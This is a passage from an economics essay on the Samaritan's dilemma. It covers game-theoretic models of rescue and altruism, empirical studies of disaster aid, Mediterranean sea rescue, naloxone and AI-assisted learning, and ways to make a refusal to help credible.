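If the team rescues everyone at a cost of 300, all three are reckless. Their benefits total 20 and the average losses total 12, which leaves 8. If it rescues nobody, only the person with a benefit of 12 is reckless, and her average loss is 10, which leaves 2. If those rescued pay the cost, the person with a benefit of 2 takes care and the other two are reckless. Their benefits total 18 and the average losses total 8, which leaves 10.

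Refusal saves 2 by stopping the person with a benefit of 2, whose recklessness was a waste. But it loses 8 by also stopping the person with a benefit of 6, whose risk was worth taking, and by leaving the person with a benefit of 12 to suffer much greater harm if she has an accident. At a cost of 800, each reckless person brings an average loss of 9, so rescuing all three gives 20 less 27, a net loss of 7, and refusing everyone would be better by 9.

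For these three people, refusing all rescues therefore gives a higher total than rescuing everyone only if the cost of a rescue is above 500. But after an accident, a team that counts everyone's losses equally will go out whenever the cost is below 900, because a rescue spares the victim 900 units of harm. If the cost is below 500, the team would not want to threaten refusal even if everyone believed it. If the cost is above 900, the team needs no commitment because it would stay at home anyway. Between 500 and 900, the team's best plan is to have people expect a refusal, but it abandons that plan and goes out once an accident happens.

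A partial refusal is worthwhile at a somewhat lower rescue cost. Suppose the team could commit to going out after only 88 of every 100 accidents, chosen by lot. A reckless person would then lose 2.08 on average, just enough to deter the one whose benefit from recklessness is 2. At a rescue cost of 300, the total would be 8.56 instead of 8. If a rescue cost less than about 250, even this partial refusal would do more harm than good. The small gain comes from the extra term in Kydland and Prescott's condition, and it disappears if the team has discretion. When an accident is drawn for refusal, going out still means a loss of 400 and staying in means a loss of 1,000, so the team goes out.

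### Where the conflict comes from

A planner may abandon the best plan even when there is no obvious conflict, because the planner and the citizens all want what is best for everyone. Stokey finds two conditions behind the problem. People's present decisions must depend on the policy they expect, and those decisions must have an *external effect*, a consequence for others that the decision-maker does not bear.

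She also points out in a footnote that the shared objective is "somewhat illusory". People in these models have symmetric but not identical payoffs, and they don't act as a team. They may all have the same tastes and opportunities, but each still cares most about her own outcome.

Suppose that 100 identical families each gain 2 by living on the flood plain instead of on the hill. Protecting a house there costs 3, which all the families share equally through taxes, and a family in an unprotected house would lose 10. The government wants the best for all of them, so it protects every house built there. A family that builds gains 2 and pays only 0.03 towards its own protection, because the other 99 families pay the remaining 2.97. All the families therefore build, and each pays 3 in tax. Each ends up 1 worse off than if they had all stayed on the hill, but no family could do better by moving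 there alone.

This also explains the part in square brackets in Kydland and Prescott's condition. If people bore all the consequences of their early decisions, they would already have chosen the point at which a small change made no difference to S. The part in brackets would be zero, and a planner who ignored it would lose nothing. The rescue example reaches its highest total, 10, when those rescued pay the cost, because each of them then counts the 3 that would otherwise fall on other people. (Whether a kind rescuer would collect the money from someone in a hospital bed is a separate question.)

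### The saver and the altruist

The consequences of a decision can fall on others through altruism as well as through taxes. If one person cares about another, she bears some of the harm he does himself. Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, show how two parties with such "overlapping" concerns can reach an inefficient outcome because one of them free-rides on the other's concern. The parties may be two individuals, a welfare office and its client, or two units of an organization.

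For example, a person may save too little for old age because an altruist will make up the shortfall. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, summarize the 1988 result and stress that the person who saves too little may be an altruist himself. If two people each know that the other cares about them, both will exploit that concern to some extent.

Lagerlöf (2002), in *Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma*, sets out a simple version with only one altruist. A saver has an income in the first period and none in the second. The altruist has an equal income in the second period, sees what he has saved and decides how much to give him. Both value an extra unit of consumption less the more they already have. (In the mathematics, their satisfaction is the logarithm of what they consume.)

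Suppose the saver and the altruist each have an income of 100. The saver gives his later consumption half the weight of his present consumption, and the altruist gives his welfare half the weight of her own consumption. If he saves nothing, her best gift is 20. She gives 0.8 less for every unit he saves, which Lagerlöf describes as an implicit tax on saving. With a tax of 80 per cent he saves nothing, so he consumes 100 in the first period and 20 in the second, and she keeps 80.

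If her gift of 20 were fixed, he would save 20, consuming 80 at the start and 40 in old age. He would prefer this outcome, and so would she, because she would still keep 80 and would be glad to see him provided for. But once he had saved 20, she would want to give him only 4. He would then have just 24 in old age, hardly more than he would get without saving, so he spends everything at the start.

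The result depends on how much she cares about him. If she weighted his welfare at less than about 0.35 times her own consumption, he would expect nothing from her and save a third of his income. Just above that weight, he would save nothing. But if she weighted his welfare at least twice as much as her own consumption, her gift would be so large that neither of them would want him to save, and the outcome would be efficient again. In this model, the dilemma therefore affects helpers with moderate concern, and a small increase in concern can cause it.

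Alger and Weibull write that everyone would benefit from a commitment not to help. That holds for people who exploit each other, because the commitment would lead each of them to save sensibly. With a single altruist, on the figures above, she would gain from a commitment never to help, but the saver would rather squander his income and receive 20. Both would gain if she committed to giving him exactly 20 whatever he saved. In the rescue example too, refusing all help was a crude way to discourage recklessness.

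Lindbeck and Weibull also briefly discuss how compulsory social security might reduce this free-riding, since people cannot spend what the state makes them save. They connect the inefficiency within organizations to what the economist János Kornai called a "soft budget constraint", where a unit can overspend because someone above it will cover the loss.

Barczyk and Kredler (2021) explain in *Blast from the past* that Lindbeck and Weibull found two equilibria for a parent and child of middling wealth who decide how much to save at the same time. In the "virtuous" equilibrium, both expect the child to manage alone, and the child saves enough to do so. In the "rotten" one, both expect the parent to help, and the child saves too little.

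Barczyk and Kredler find that a parent who moves first can choose whether the child saves enough to stand alone or relies on later help. At a certain level of wealth, the child is indifferent between the two, but the parent strictly prefers the child to save. Just below that level, a gift at the start can tip the child into saving, and the child then consumes less in the first period than it would have without the gift. This works in a two-period game, but if the relationship has no fixed end, the child may spend the money and ask again, and a parent who foresees this may never make the gift. An early gift also helps a poor saver more than it helps a climber, who has the means to check her rope but lacks the will.

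### The rotten kid

In Gary Becker's rotten-kid theorem, by contrast, the altruist's freedom to decide last helps, because it gives even a selfish child a reason to act in the family's interest. Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, adds the condition that the head of the family must be giving money to every other member.

Suppose a mother has 100 and her son has 20, and she always divides the family's money so that each has 60. The son could earn another 10 by doing something that would cost his mother 30. The family's total would then fall from 120 to 100, and his share from 60 to 50, so he doesn't do it. But if she had promised him a fixed gift of 40, he would have 70 instead of 60 after harming her. In this family, committing to a fixed gift is a mistake, because the mother's discretion to adjust the gift leads the son to take full account of his effect on her.

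The mother shares out the money after the son has acted, just as the altruist gives after the saver has saved. But the son can change only the amount of money to be shared, and a unit given to him always costs his mother exactly one unit. The saver decides how poor he will be when the altruist chooses how much to give. If he reaches old age with nothing, each unit she gives is worth more to him, and because she cares about him, she gives more.

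Bergstrom's *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989) shows by examples that the theorem fails without *transferable utility*, which roughly means that the family can pass well-being from one member to another at a rate that their actions cannot change. For instance, if a child enjoys leisure as well as money, and values money more when he has time to spend it, he can take too much leisure and draw a larger gift. Bergstrom's later article adds that the theorem can fail when families face all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to move or have a child.

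Bruce and Waldman (1990), in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, add a second period to Becker's model so that both problems arise in the same family. If the parent will make a gift in the second period, a selfish child chooses the action that maximizes the family's income, as Becker said. But he also consumes too much in the first period, because having less saved raises the gift.

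Dijkstra's general model has one altruist and any number of selfish people. An altruist who moves first can reach the outcome she likes best if and only if a selfish person's action has no net effect on anyone else. An altruist who moves last can reach it if and only if selfish people cannot affect how much of her own well-being she must give up to improve theirs by a given amount. When this second condition holds, a government that does what is best at each moment achieves the best result, so Kydland and Prescott's warning does not apply.

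Rescue from avoidable danger meets neither condition. Someone who is reckless while others are committed to rescuing her imposes a burden on them. An accident also increases the benefit of a given amount of help far more than a lack of savings does. Before the accident, 300 units of other people's effort could do almost nothing for her, and afterwards the same effort spares her 900 units of harm.

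## How much risk-taking expected rescue induces

In the climber's game, skipping the check made an accident ten times as likely, but that figure was made up. To measure how much expecting rescue reduces the care people take, researchers have to compare people who expect it with similar people who don't. This is difficult because nobody records what people expected. Rescuers also go where danger is already high, so places with many rescues tend to have many accidents whether or not the prospect of rescue causes any of them.

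### Disaster aid

Governments and donors often pay for part of the damage after a flood, a storm or a failed harvest. People who count on this may prepare less, insure less, or put less effort into whatever they could lose.

Raschky and Schwindt (2016), in *Aid, catastrophes and the Samaritan's dilemma*, related past foreign aid to the occurrence and death tolls of 5,089 major natural disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. Their results suggest that aid weakens a country's incentive to protect itself, especially in poorer countries with weaker political institutions.

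The main weakness is that they inferred neglected defences from disasters and deaths, which have many other causes. Donors may also give more to countries whose defences were already weak. An earlier version, *Aid, natural disasters and the samaritan's dilemma* (2009), covered 1980 to 2002 and allowed for the possibility that aid also helps to prevent losses. For storms, the harmful effect was larger than the preventive one, but the evidence for floods and earthquakes was mixed. If governments were simply counting on foreign help, one would expect them to neglect flood defences as readily as storm shelters. The ministers who make these choices also seldom die in the disasters, so their neglect is poor evidence of how people treat dangers to their own lives.

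American farmers can buy crop insurance, but they have also come to expect federal disaster payments. In *Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?*, Deryugina and Kirwan (2018) estimated how much this expectation affects farmers' behavior. They found an effect on the decision to insure that they call quantitatively important. Farmers who expected aid also spent less on farm inputs.

The finding on inputs is more telling than the one on insurance. A farmer who drops his insurance because he expects a bailout has moved a possible loss from the insurer to the taxpayer, but his crop is in no more danger than before. If he also spends less on growing it, he is making less effort, as Buchanan's recipient does. The evidence is again weakened because researchers have to estimate expectations instead of observing them.

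Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, combined yearly records of American households' flood insurance from 2000 to 2011 with records of federal grants and low-interest loans after disasters. Aid is not given at random, so they used statistical methods meant to separate its effect from that of the disaster. According to R Street's *Wharton study finds disaster aid displaces property insurance*, an earlier version of the study estimated that each additional $1,000 in a ZIP code's average grant reduced insurance by up to $6,000.

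The $6,000 is a reduction in the most a policy could pay out, while the $1,000 is money households received, so the sixfold difference does not necessarily mean they overreacted. A family might reasonably give up a lot of cover it will probably never use for a smaller sum it expects to get. It would still be badly exposed if a flood destroyed its house, because a grant of that size would not pay for rebuilding.

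*Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* seems to contradict this result. It found that federal payouts in a county raised the number of flood policies by 5.2 per cent in the following year and their total insured value by 4.6 per cent. One likely reason is that people who receive federal aid have to maintain flood insurance afterwards, a requirement Kousky (2016) notes in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* A flood also reminds people that they are at risk. On these figures, the average cover per policy fell by about half a per cent, so aid could bring more households into insurance while each buys slightly less of it.

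All these responses involve money or public works. Aid can replace a lost crop more or less completely, but a rescue team can arrive too late. One might therefore expect people to respond much less to the prospect of rescue when they could die.

### Rescue at sea

The sea between North Africa and Italy is one of the deadliest migration routes in the world. *Into the Storm* (2026), a report by SOS MEDITERRANEE, which runs a rescue ship there, puts the known toll between January 2016 and December 2025 at 19,655 people or more. In October 2013, after a shipwreck near the island of Lampedusa killed more than 350 people, Italy began Mare Nostrum, a large naval rescue operation. Critics soon argued that it was a "pull factor", leading more people to attempt the crossing.

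In *Migrants at Sea*, Deiana, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2022) supported the critics on this point. They combined daily records of crossings from the Italian police with records of deaths, boat types and wave heights. They could not observe what would have happened without rescue, so they looked for indirect evidence of its influence.

Their argument starts with smugglers' choice between sturdy wooden boats and cheap inflatable ones. A nearby rescue ship helps an inflatable more than a wooden boat, which would probably have arrived anyway. Some people who would have paid for a wooden boat therefore accept an inflatable, and others who could not have afforded to go at all now set out. Inflatables handle waves badly, so if rescue has moved the trade into them, departures should fall more steeply on rough days than they did before.

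Deiana and colleagues found that, from 2013 to 2017, an increase of 10 centimetres in wave height reduced crossings on safe boats by 9 to 15 per cent. When rescue was intense and nearly all the boats were unsafe, it reduced crossings by a further 41 to 65 per cent. They compared days in the same week, so a slow change such as a worsening war could not easily explain these results. From these figures and the prices of the two kinds of passage, they estimated that inflatables were about ten times less safe. They concluded that rescue had led to more crossings, more danger per crossing and more deaths in total.

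The sensitivity to waves is good evidence that many people were travelling in fragile boats, but weaker evidence that they were doing so because of rescue. Under the small patrol operation before Mare Nostrum, 11 per cent of attempted crossings were on inflatables. The share rose by only 6 percentage points during Mare Nostrum, which could be due to chance. It rose by 61 points during a later European operation that began in May 2015. By then European forces were also destroying smugglers' boats, which gave smugglers a separate reason to use boats they could afford to lose.

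Deiana and colleagues also point to August 2017, when an Italian code of conduct and pressure from the Libyan Coast Guard led most private rescue ships to leave Libyan waters. Crossing attempts fell sharply, and the share made on inflatables dropped from about 80 per cent to about 40 per cent. But the European Union had banned exports of inflatables to Libya the month before. The Libyan Coast Guard was also turning back more boats, which the Italian records leave out, so some of the apparent fall in attempts may have been a fall in successful ones.

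Rodríguez Sánchez, Wucherpfennig and colleagues (2023), in *Search-and-rescue in the Central Mediterranean Route does not induce migration*, came to the opposite conclusion about the number of crossings. They predicted how many people would attempt to cross each month from conditions that rescue could hardly affect, such as conflicts, commodity prices, exchange rates, natural disasters and air traffic. They fitted their model to the months before a change in rescue policy, then compared its predictions with the number of attempts afterwards.

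The number of crossing attempts stayed close to the prediction after Mare Nostrum began in October 2013, and again after private organisations began rescuing people in August 2014. After the Libyan Coast Guard began systematically returning boats in 2017, there were fewer attempts than predicted, which shows that the method can detect a large effect.

| | Deiana and colleagues | Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues |
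|---|---|---|
| **Unit of time** | Day | Month |
| **What counts as an attempt** | Arrivals in Italy and deaths | Arrivals in Italy and Malta, deaths, and people returned to Libya or Tunisia |
| **Comparison** | Calmer and rougher days in the same week, with and without intense rescue | Attempts predicted from outside conditions |
| **Number of attempts** | Rescue increased it | No discernible effect |
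| **Danger of crossing** | Rescue increased it | Death rate lower during rescue operations |

Failing to find a difference does not show that there was none. The prediction for Mare Nostrum rested on less than three years of data, from a period that included the fall of the Libyan government, and it became less reliable the further ahead it went. The prediction used to test private rescue was fitted to data that included ten months of Mare Nostrum, so if state rescue had already raised the number of crossings, the prediction would have included part of that rise. The lower death rate is only descriptive, and both studies depend on incomplete counts of people who drowned.

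Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues object that studies like the one by Deiana and colleagues rest on untested assumptions about a hidden market. Little is known about what smugglers charge, how safe their boats are, or how much choice migrants have about either. This is a fair criticism of the claim that rescue increased total deaths, because it depends on the model at several points.

*When risk and rescue matter* (Langlotz 2025) suggests how both studies could be partly right. It combined an experiment in Nigeria with detailed records of departures and of private rescue ships. Information about rescue changed how dangerous people in Nigeria thought the crossing was, but not whether they intended to go. On the coast, however, more boats left on days when more rescue ships were available.

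Suppose smugglers send 20 boats a month and rescue ships are nearby on half of the days. If 15 of the boats leave on those days, daily records will show three times as many departures when help is near, even though the monthly total is still 20. Rescue can therefore affect when boats leave, and perhaps which boats smugglers use, without much affecting how many people leave home, because most people have already decided to migrate by the time they reach the Libyan coast.

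Throughout this debate, it is also hard to separate the fear of drowning from the fear of being sent back. Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama (2024), in *Strategic choices of migrants and smugglers in the Central Mediterranean sea*, estimated that when the chance of rescue fell from 90 to 50 per cent, attempted crossings fell from more than 14,600 a month to about 3,400, though their model explains only about a fifth of the variation in crossings. But by "rescue" they mean rescue to Europe, and the alternative is mostly return to Libya by its coast guard, so the people who stopped coming may have feared a Libyan detention centre more than drowning.

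European ships that rescue migrants also take them where they were trying to go. More people might therefore set out even if they were no less afraid of drowning, so a rise in crossings would overstate how much the prospect of survival alone leads people to take risks.

Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama also found that as interceptions increased, smugglers used more wooden boats and put fewer people on board. For rubber boats, they estimated that carrying 50 people or fewer became a better choice than carrying more than 100 once the Libyan Coast Guard was intercepting nearly 60 per cent of migrants. This supports the view that smugglers adapt to the help they expect. But the remaining crossings were probably more dangerous, because a boat in trouble was less likely to meet a rescuer.

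### Naloxone

An overdose of heroin or another opioid can kill by stopping a person's breathing, and the drug naloxone can reverse it if someone gives it in time. American states passed laws in different years to make naloxone easier to get. In *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2022) used these differences in timing as a natural experiment.

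Doleac and Mukherjee found that wider access to naloxone led to more opioid-related emergency room visits and more opioid-related theft, with no measurable net reduction in deaths. In an early draft of the study, the laws added 266 emergency visits per 100,000 residents each quarter, according to Reason's *Does the 'Moral Hazard' of Lifesaving Naloxone Justify Making It Hard*. Doleac and Mukherjee argued that each use of opioids had become less dangerous but people used them more often, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

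For deaths to stay the same, use has to rise enough to offset the reduction in risk. If the laws made each use 10 per cent less likely to kill, use would have to rise by 11 per cent. If they halved the risk, use would have to double. The explanation is therefore easier to believe if the laws did little to reduce the risk.

In CNBC's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018), Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, objected that the study assumed people had naloxone as soon as a law passed, when they did not. If she is right, the lack of a fall in deaths is evidence about the laws, not the drug. But her objection also makes the rise in emergency visits harder to explain, because people have little reason to become more reckless over a drug they can't get, unless they believe it is available.

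The visits are an ambiguous sign of recklessness. They could increase even if nobody took less care, because someone who gives a friend naloxone may then call an ambulance, and a person whose life it saves can overdose again. The rise in theft suggests more directly that people were using more opioids, though part of it could also come from people who survived and kept using. States may also have passed these laws when their overdose problem was getting worse, which would make naloxone look worse in any later comparison.

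A smaller effect on behaviour remains plausible, and an average across the country can hide places where the laws saved many lives. Doleac and Mukherjee, who do not argue for withholding the drug, conclude that it has a clear and important role in reducing harm but may do little to reduce total deaths without other measures.

### Help from AI

Researchers studying AI assistants can randomly assign who gets help, which the studies of disaster aid, sea rescue and naloxone could not do. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 participants in total. One group solved problems with an AI assistant that would give the answer if asked, and the other worked without one. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and both groups did three more problems unaided. The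 table shows the results for those three problems after excluding some participants, such as those who failed an attention check.

| Task | People | Solved: AI group | Solved: others | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractions** | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| **Fractions, with a pretest** | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| **Reading** | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

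People who had used the assistant solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test by asking the AI for the answers. The rule helped remove 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the AI group, so more weak solvers may have remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test beforehand without help, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

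How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, about the same as people who had never had the assistant. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

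A larger trial in schools had similar results. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises the results: students with this access did 48 per cent better than the comparison group during practice and 17 per cent worse in an exam without help. The trial also included a tutor designed to guide students through a problem instead of giving them the answer. Liu and colleagues report that this version partly reduced the harm. In the terms used earlier for a farming family, a finished answer substitutes for effort, while a good hint can complement it.

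*Faster Completion, Less Learning* extends this from experiments to ordinary use. It analyzes millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT. It compares problems that AI could answer more or less easily, and settings where students were supervised more or less closely. It finds that AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them.

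These results show that people can make less effort after receiving help, but the climber makes less effort because she expects help later. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people started skipping problems after the assistant was no longer available. The instructions asked them not to use any other help, so nobody skipped a problem in the hope that an AI would step in. Their pay did not depend on their answers either, so they lost no money by giving up.

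Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations. People who have seen a machine finish a task in seconds may find it more tiresome to do themselves. They have also had less practice and less chance to find out what they can do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes overreliance on AI, meaning reliance beyond its abilities, as typically unintentional. But the climber relies on the rescue team deliberately and, given what she knows about the team, correctly.

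A threat not to rescue can reduce risk-taking only if people believe it before the accident. A tutor that withholds answers, by contrast, helps students by making them practise, even if they did not expect it to refuse. The tutor can also keep refusing easily, because a student who is stuck on a fraction is in no danger.

An experiment could test for strategic reliance by varying whether people expect help. Researchers could give everyone the same material to study, tell half of them that an AI will be available during the test, and pay them all for correct answers. If the people who expected help studied less, they would be behaving like a climber who takes more risks because he expects to be rescued. The researchers could then announce that there would be no help and check who believed them.

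### From carelessness to refusal

Even good evidence that people take more risks when they expect rescue would not show that a rescuer should refuse. The extra risk might do less harm than the rescues prevent, and announcing a refusal might not make anyone more careful.

The clearest evidence in these studies that expected rescue changes behaviour comes from people who do not face the physical danger themselves. Farmers and householders risk money, and smugglers decide when a boat leaves but usually stay on shore. The evidence is less clear for people who would drown or stop breathing. This is to be expected if rescue is uncertain and unpleasant, because fear then gives people a strong reason to be careful whatever the rescuers do.

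Rescue leaves the people in danger worse off on average only if it increases the frequency of accidents by a larger factor than it reduces the harm from each one. In the climber's game, the prospect of rescue made accidents ten times as frequent, but a rescued climber lost only a twentieth as much, so her average loss from accidents was halved. The case against rescue in that game depended on the burden on the team. None of the studies above measures both factors well, and the insurance studies were not designed to.

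Even a rise in deaths might not justify curtailing rescue. Deiana and colleagues believe that sea rescue increased deaths but almost certainly made migrants better off as a group, because many more could afford a journey they badly wanted to make. They stress that their findings do not imply that governments should curtail rescue. People who boarded inflatable boats may not have known how dangerous the boats were, but anyone who wants to end rescue for the migrants' own good has to explain why the migrants' choices should count for so little.

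Evidence on announcements is thinner. Beber, Ebert and Sievert (2026) asked 989 men aged 18 to 40 in four Senegalese cities how various changes in German asylum policy would affect their intention to migrate. Moving the asylum process outside Europe lowered it substantially. A longer wait for full benefits had only a small effect, and faster decisions or a payment card in place of cash had no effect. So people do respond to some policies, but the researchers invited the men to suppose that each policy was in force, and they might not believe an announced refusal. Langlotz's result in Nigeria is another reason for doubt. If learning about rescue does not change people's plans, learning that it has ended may not either.

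Smugglers pay closer attention, but to the rescue ships. According to an investigation that Deiana and colleagues cite, they tracked Mare Nostrum's vessels on a public website. An announcement would probably matter little to them, because they can check whether the rescuers are there.

Europe reduced rescue for a time. Mare Nostrum ended in October 2014, after critics including a British minister said it encouraged crossings. Its European replacement, Triton, was mainly for border surveillance. At first it patrolled only up to about 56 kilometres from the Italian and Maltese coasts, whereas Mare Nostrum had gone as far as 244 kilometres south of Lampedusa. Europe never refused rescue completely, since international law still obliged Triton's ships to help boats in distress. In April 2015, two shipwrecks within a week killed more than a thousand people. From May, after six months of reduced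 patrols, Triton had more money and a range of 256 kilometres.

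## Ways to make refusal credible or unnecessary

European governments could expand Triton quickly in 2015 because they had cut their patrols without giving up the power to restore them. A helper who wants people to believe she will refuse must make it hard to change her mind. She can adopt rules that take time to change, hand the decision to someone sterner, build a reputation for refusing, or work through a charity whose constitution limits what it gives. She can also keep rescuing people and make them careful in other ways, such as banning the risky activity, charging for rescue, insuring people beforehand or giving help that prevents trouble.

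### Rules that take time to change

Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that would take effect only after two years. A government tempted by a quick boom could still change the rules, but the change would take effect too late to surprise anyone. They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them.

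Suppose a parliament abolishes flood relief, and any law restoring it takes two years to come into force. Someone thinking of building on a flood plain knows that a public outcry after a flood will not get him relief the next month. But he can still hope to get it in two years, and a bank might lend against it. The delay deters him only if help loses most of its value by arriving late. The same delay would deter the climber far more, since a rescue two years late would be useless to her.

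Kydland and Prescott proposed making policy rules hard to change "in all but emergency situations". That exception is reasonable for tax rates, but every call to a mountain rescue team is an emergency, so a team with the same exception could easily drop its rule whenever someone called.

Legislators who can impose a delay can usually repeal it too. Haubrich and Ritter (1996), in *Dynamic Commitment and Imperfect Policy Rules*, point out that governments cannot bind themselves irrevocably. They can only choose among commitments that cost more or less to make and to break, from campaign promises to constitutions. In the climber's game, going out after all reduces the combined loss by 75, so a penalty smaller than that would not keep the team in its hut. (The makers of an AI might be able to write a commitment into its design.)

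Stokey argues that rules can also help because shortsighted governments sometimes hold office. In her model, farsighted and shortsighted governments alternate at random. If shortsighted ones are common enough, a well-designed simple rule can be worth having, because it restrains them a great deal and changes the policy of farsighted governments only slightly.

### A sterner agent

Buchanan thought that a helper who lacked the courage to refuse might hand the decision to an agent. In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff similarly proposed that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker gains less from surprise inflation, so people expect less inflation. But he also does too little to soften shocks to employment, so Rogoff concluded that he should still give some weight to employment.

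The same holds for rescue. Suppose a rescue costs 15 on an ordinary night and 65 in a storm, and one accident in ten happens in a storm that nobody could forecast. The average cost is still 20. The valley's residents give a climber's losses the same weight as their own. They can run the rescue team themselves or appoint a manager who gives those losses less weight.

| Weight on climber's losses | Ordinary night | Storm | Climber | Total loss per climb |
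|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (the valley itself)** | Team goes | Team goes | Skips the check | 2.50 |
| **0.5** | Team goes | Team stays | Checks | 1.28 |
| **0.1** | Team stays | Team stays | Checks | 2.00 |

The moderately stern manager does best. He leaves one injured climber in ten on the wall, which is enough to make climbers check their ropes, and rescues the rest. His results are almost as good as those of a conditional refusal (1.25), and he doesn't need to know who was careful.

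But on a stormy night, the valley would rather send the team, because it loses 70 by sending it and 100 by not sending it. If the valley can overrule or dismiss the manager in time, climbers will expect it to. Schmidtchen's claim that only delegation solves the dilemma therefore depends on the appointment being harder to reverse than the refusal. A fixed term would help, as would making the manager unreachable at night.

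The development economist Jakob Svensson applied the idea to foreign aid in 2000. If donors give most to the countries with the most poverty, a government that reduces poverty loses aid. Svensson argued that the poor might gain if donors gave part of their budget to an agency that was less averse to poverty than they were. Delegation helps only if the agent is stricter than the helper, but aid agencies tend to attract people who care more than most. *Bureaucratic Altruism in International Transfers* argues that channeling altruism through international organizations can make things worse. Recipients differ and affect one another, so the harm can go beyond a loss of self-reliance.

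### Reputation

A helper who deals with many people, or with the same person many times, may refuse today in order to influence what others expect tomorrow. Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in 1983 that concern for future expectations can restrain even a policymaker with full discretion. In their model, a central bank that creates surprise inflation loses the public's trust for one period, during which people expect high inflation. The bank keeps its word if this loss outweighs the gain from the surprise. As Stokey notes, the result requires repeated dealings and enough patience.

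The rescue team benefits from keeping a reputation for conditional refusal if it cares about at least 60 later climbs, the number needed to make up for one refusal. In a valley with 200 climbs a year, 60 climbs take less than four months. On a remote peak with three climbs a year, they take twenty years, and few teams would leave someone to die for a benefit so far away.

People must also be able to see whether the helper kept her word. Stokey illustrates this with a central bank that can promise either a fixed exchange rate or a certain rate of money growth. Everyone can see the exchange rate, but in her model people can only infer money growth from inflation, which also changes for other reasons. An accidental rise in inflation can therefore look like a broken promise and destroy trust in a bank that did nothing wrong. For this reason, a bank that relies on its reputation may prefer to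 promise an exchange rate even if money growth would control inflation more closely, whereas a bank that could bind itself would choose whichever measure controlled inflation more closely.

Everyone in the valley hears the rescue helicopter, but few people know whether the climber had checked her anchors. If the team refuses to rescue only careless climbers, people may mistake each rescue of a careful one for weakness. The team can more easily build a reputation for refusing if it refuses everyone, but that means abandoning careful climbers too.

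### A charity bound by its own rules

In October 1871, a fire in Chicago killed more than 300 people and left over a third of the city's 300,000 inhabitants homeless. The mayor gave the Chicago Relief and Aid Society, a private charity dating from 1850, all the donations sent to the city. Skarbek (2014), in *The Chicago Fire of 1871*, describes how the Society distributed relief under thirteen rules it had adopted for ordinary times.

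The Society's rules allowed only temporary help, usually small quantities of supplies. A visitor had to investigate each case. Able-bodied men were offered work instead of relief, and the Society stopped helping anyone who showed "a purpose to depend on alms". If it had supported a family through a winter because they had no work, and they then refused a suitable job, it gave them nothing more.

The Society enforced these rules partly through people who knew the applicants. A tailor named Lawrence Saddler got building materials after his pastor and a merchant vouched for him. Kate Moran applied with a letter that called her destitute, but a visitor reported that she had concealed three tenants, a new milk cow and a sale of property. The Society rejected her application as "a perfect fraud". It was able to refuse applicants in large numbers, and by May 1873 it had approved 9,962 of 16,299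 applications for capital, tools and machinery.

Skarbek thinks the relief effort succeeded, partly because of the rules. She also stresses that the Society's 21 directors had fortunes and reputations at stake in the city's recovery. By the winter of 1873, the number of families on relief had fallen by 86.5 per cent. Much of this would probably have happened anyway, since rebuilding a city creates jobs. Skarbek acknowledges that a single case cannot show whether a central agency would have done better.

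The Society also had an easier task than a rescue team. Refusing someone a sewing machine is less painful than leaving someone to die. Most victims could not have prevented the fire, so the rules protected their effort to recover from it. The Society's limits were also subject to pressure. After a financial panic in 1873, unemployed workers demanded the money left over from the fire relief, and the Society extended its aid to 9,710 families.

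Skarbek's later article, *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma*, traces the rules to ethical values that the members shared. This supports Buchanan's hope that an ethic could supply strategic courage. It also means the Society's constitution may have worked because its members were already willing to refuse people. If so, a charity whose members were less willing to refuse could copy the thirteen rules and gain little.

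### Simple rules and escape clauses

A simple rule is easy to check but can do great harm in a situation that nobody foresaw. Haubrich and Ritter compare simple and detailed rules in a model of a central bank that dislikes both inflation and departures of output from its target. The bank can soften unexpected shocks to output by letting inflation vary, which a simple rule forbids. A fully detailed rule specifies the right response to every shock. Discretion softens shocks just as well but adds the usual excess inflation.

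The table shows the average losses in their model if the bank dislikes both problems equally and the temptation to inflate equals 1.

| Policy | Small shocks (variance 1) | Large shocks (variance 4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Discretion** | 2.5 | 4 |
| **Simple rule** | 2 | 5 |
| **Fully detailed rule** | 1.5 | 3 |

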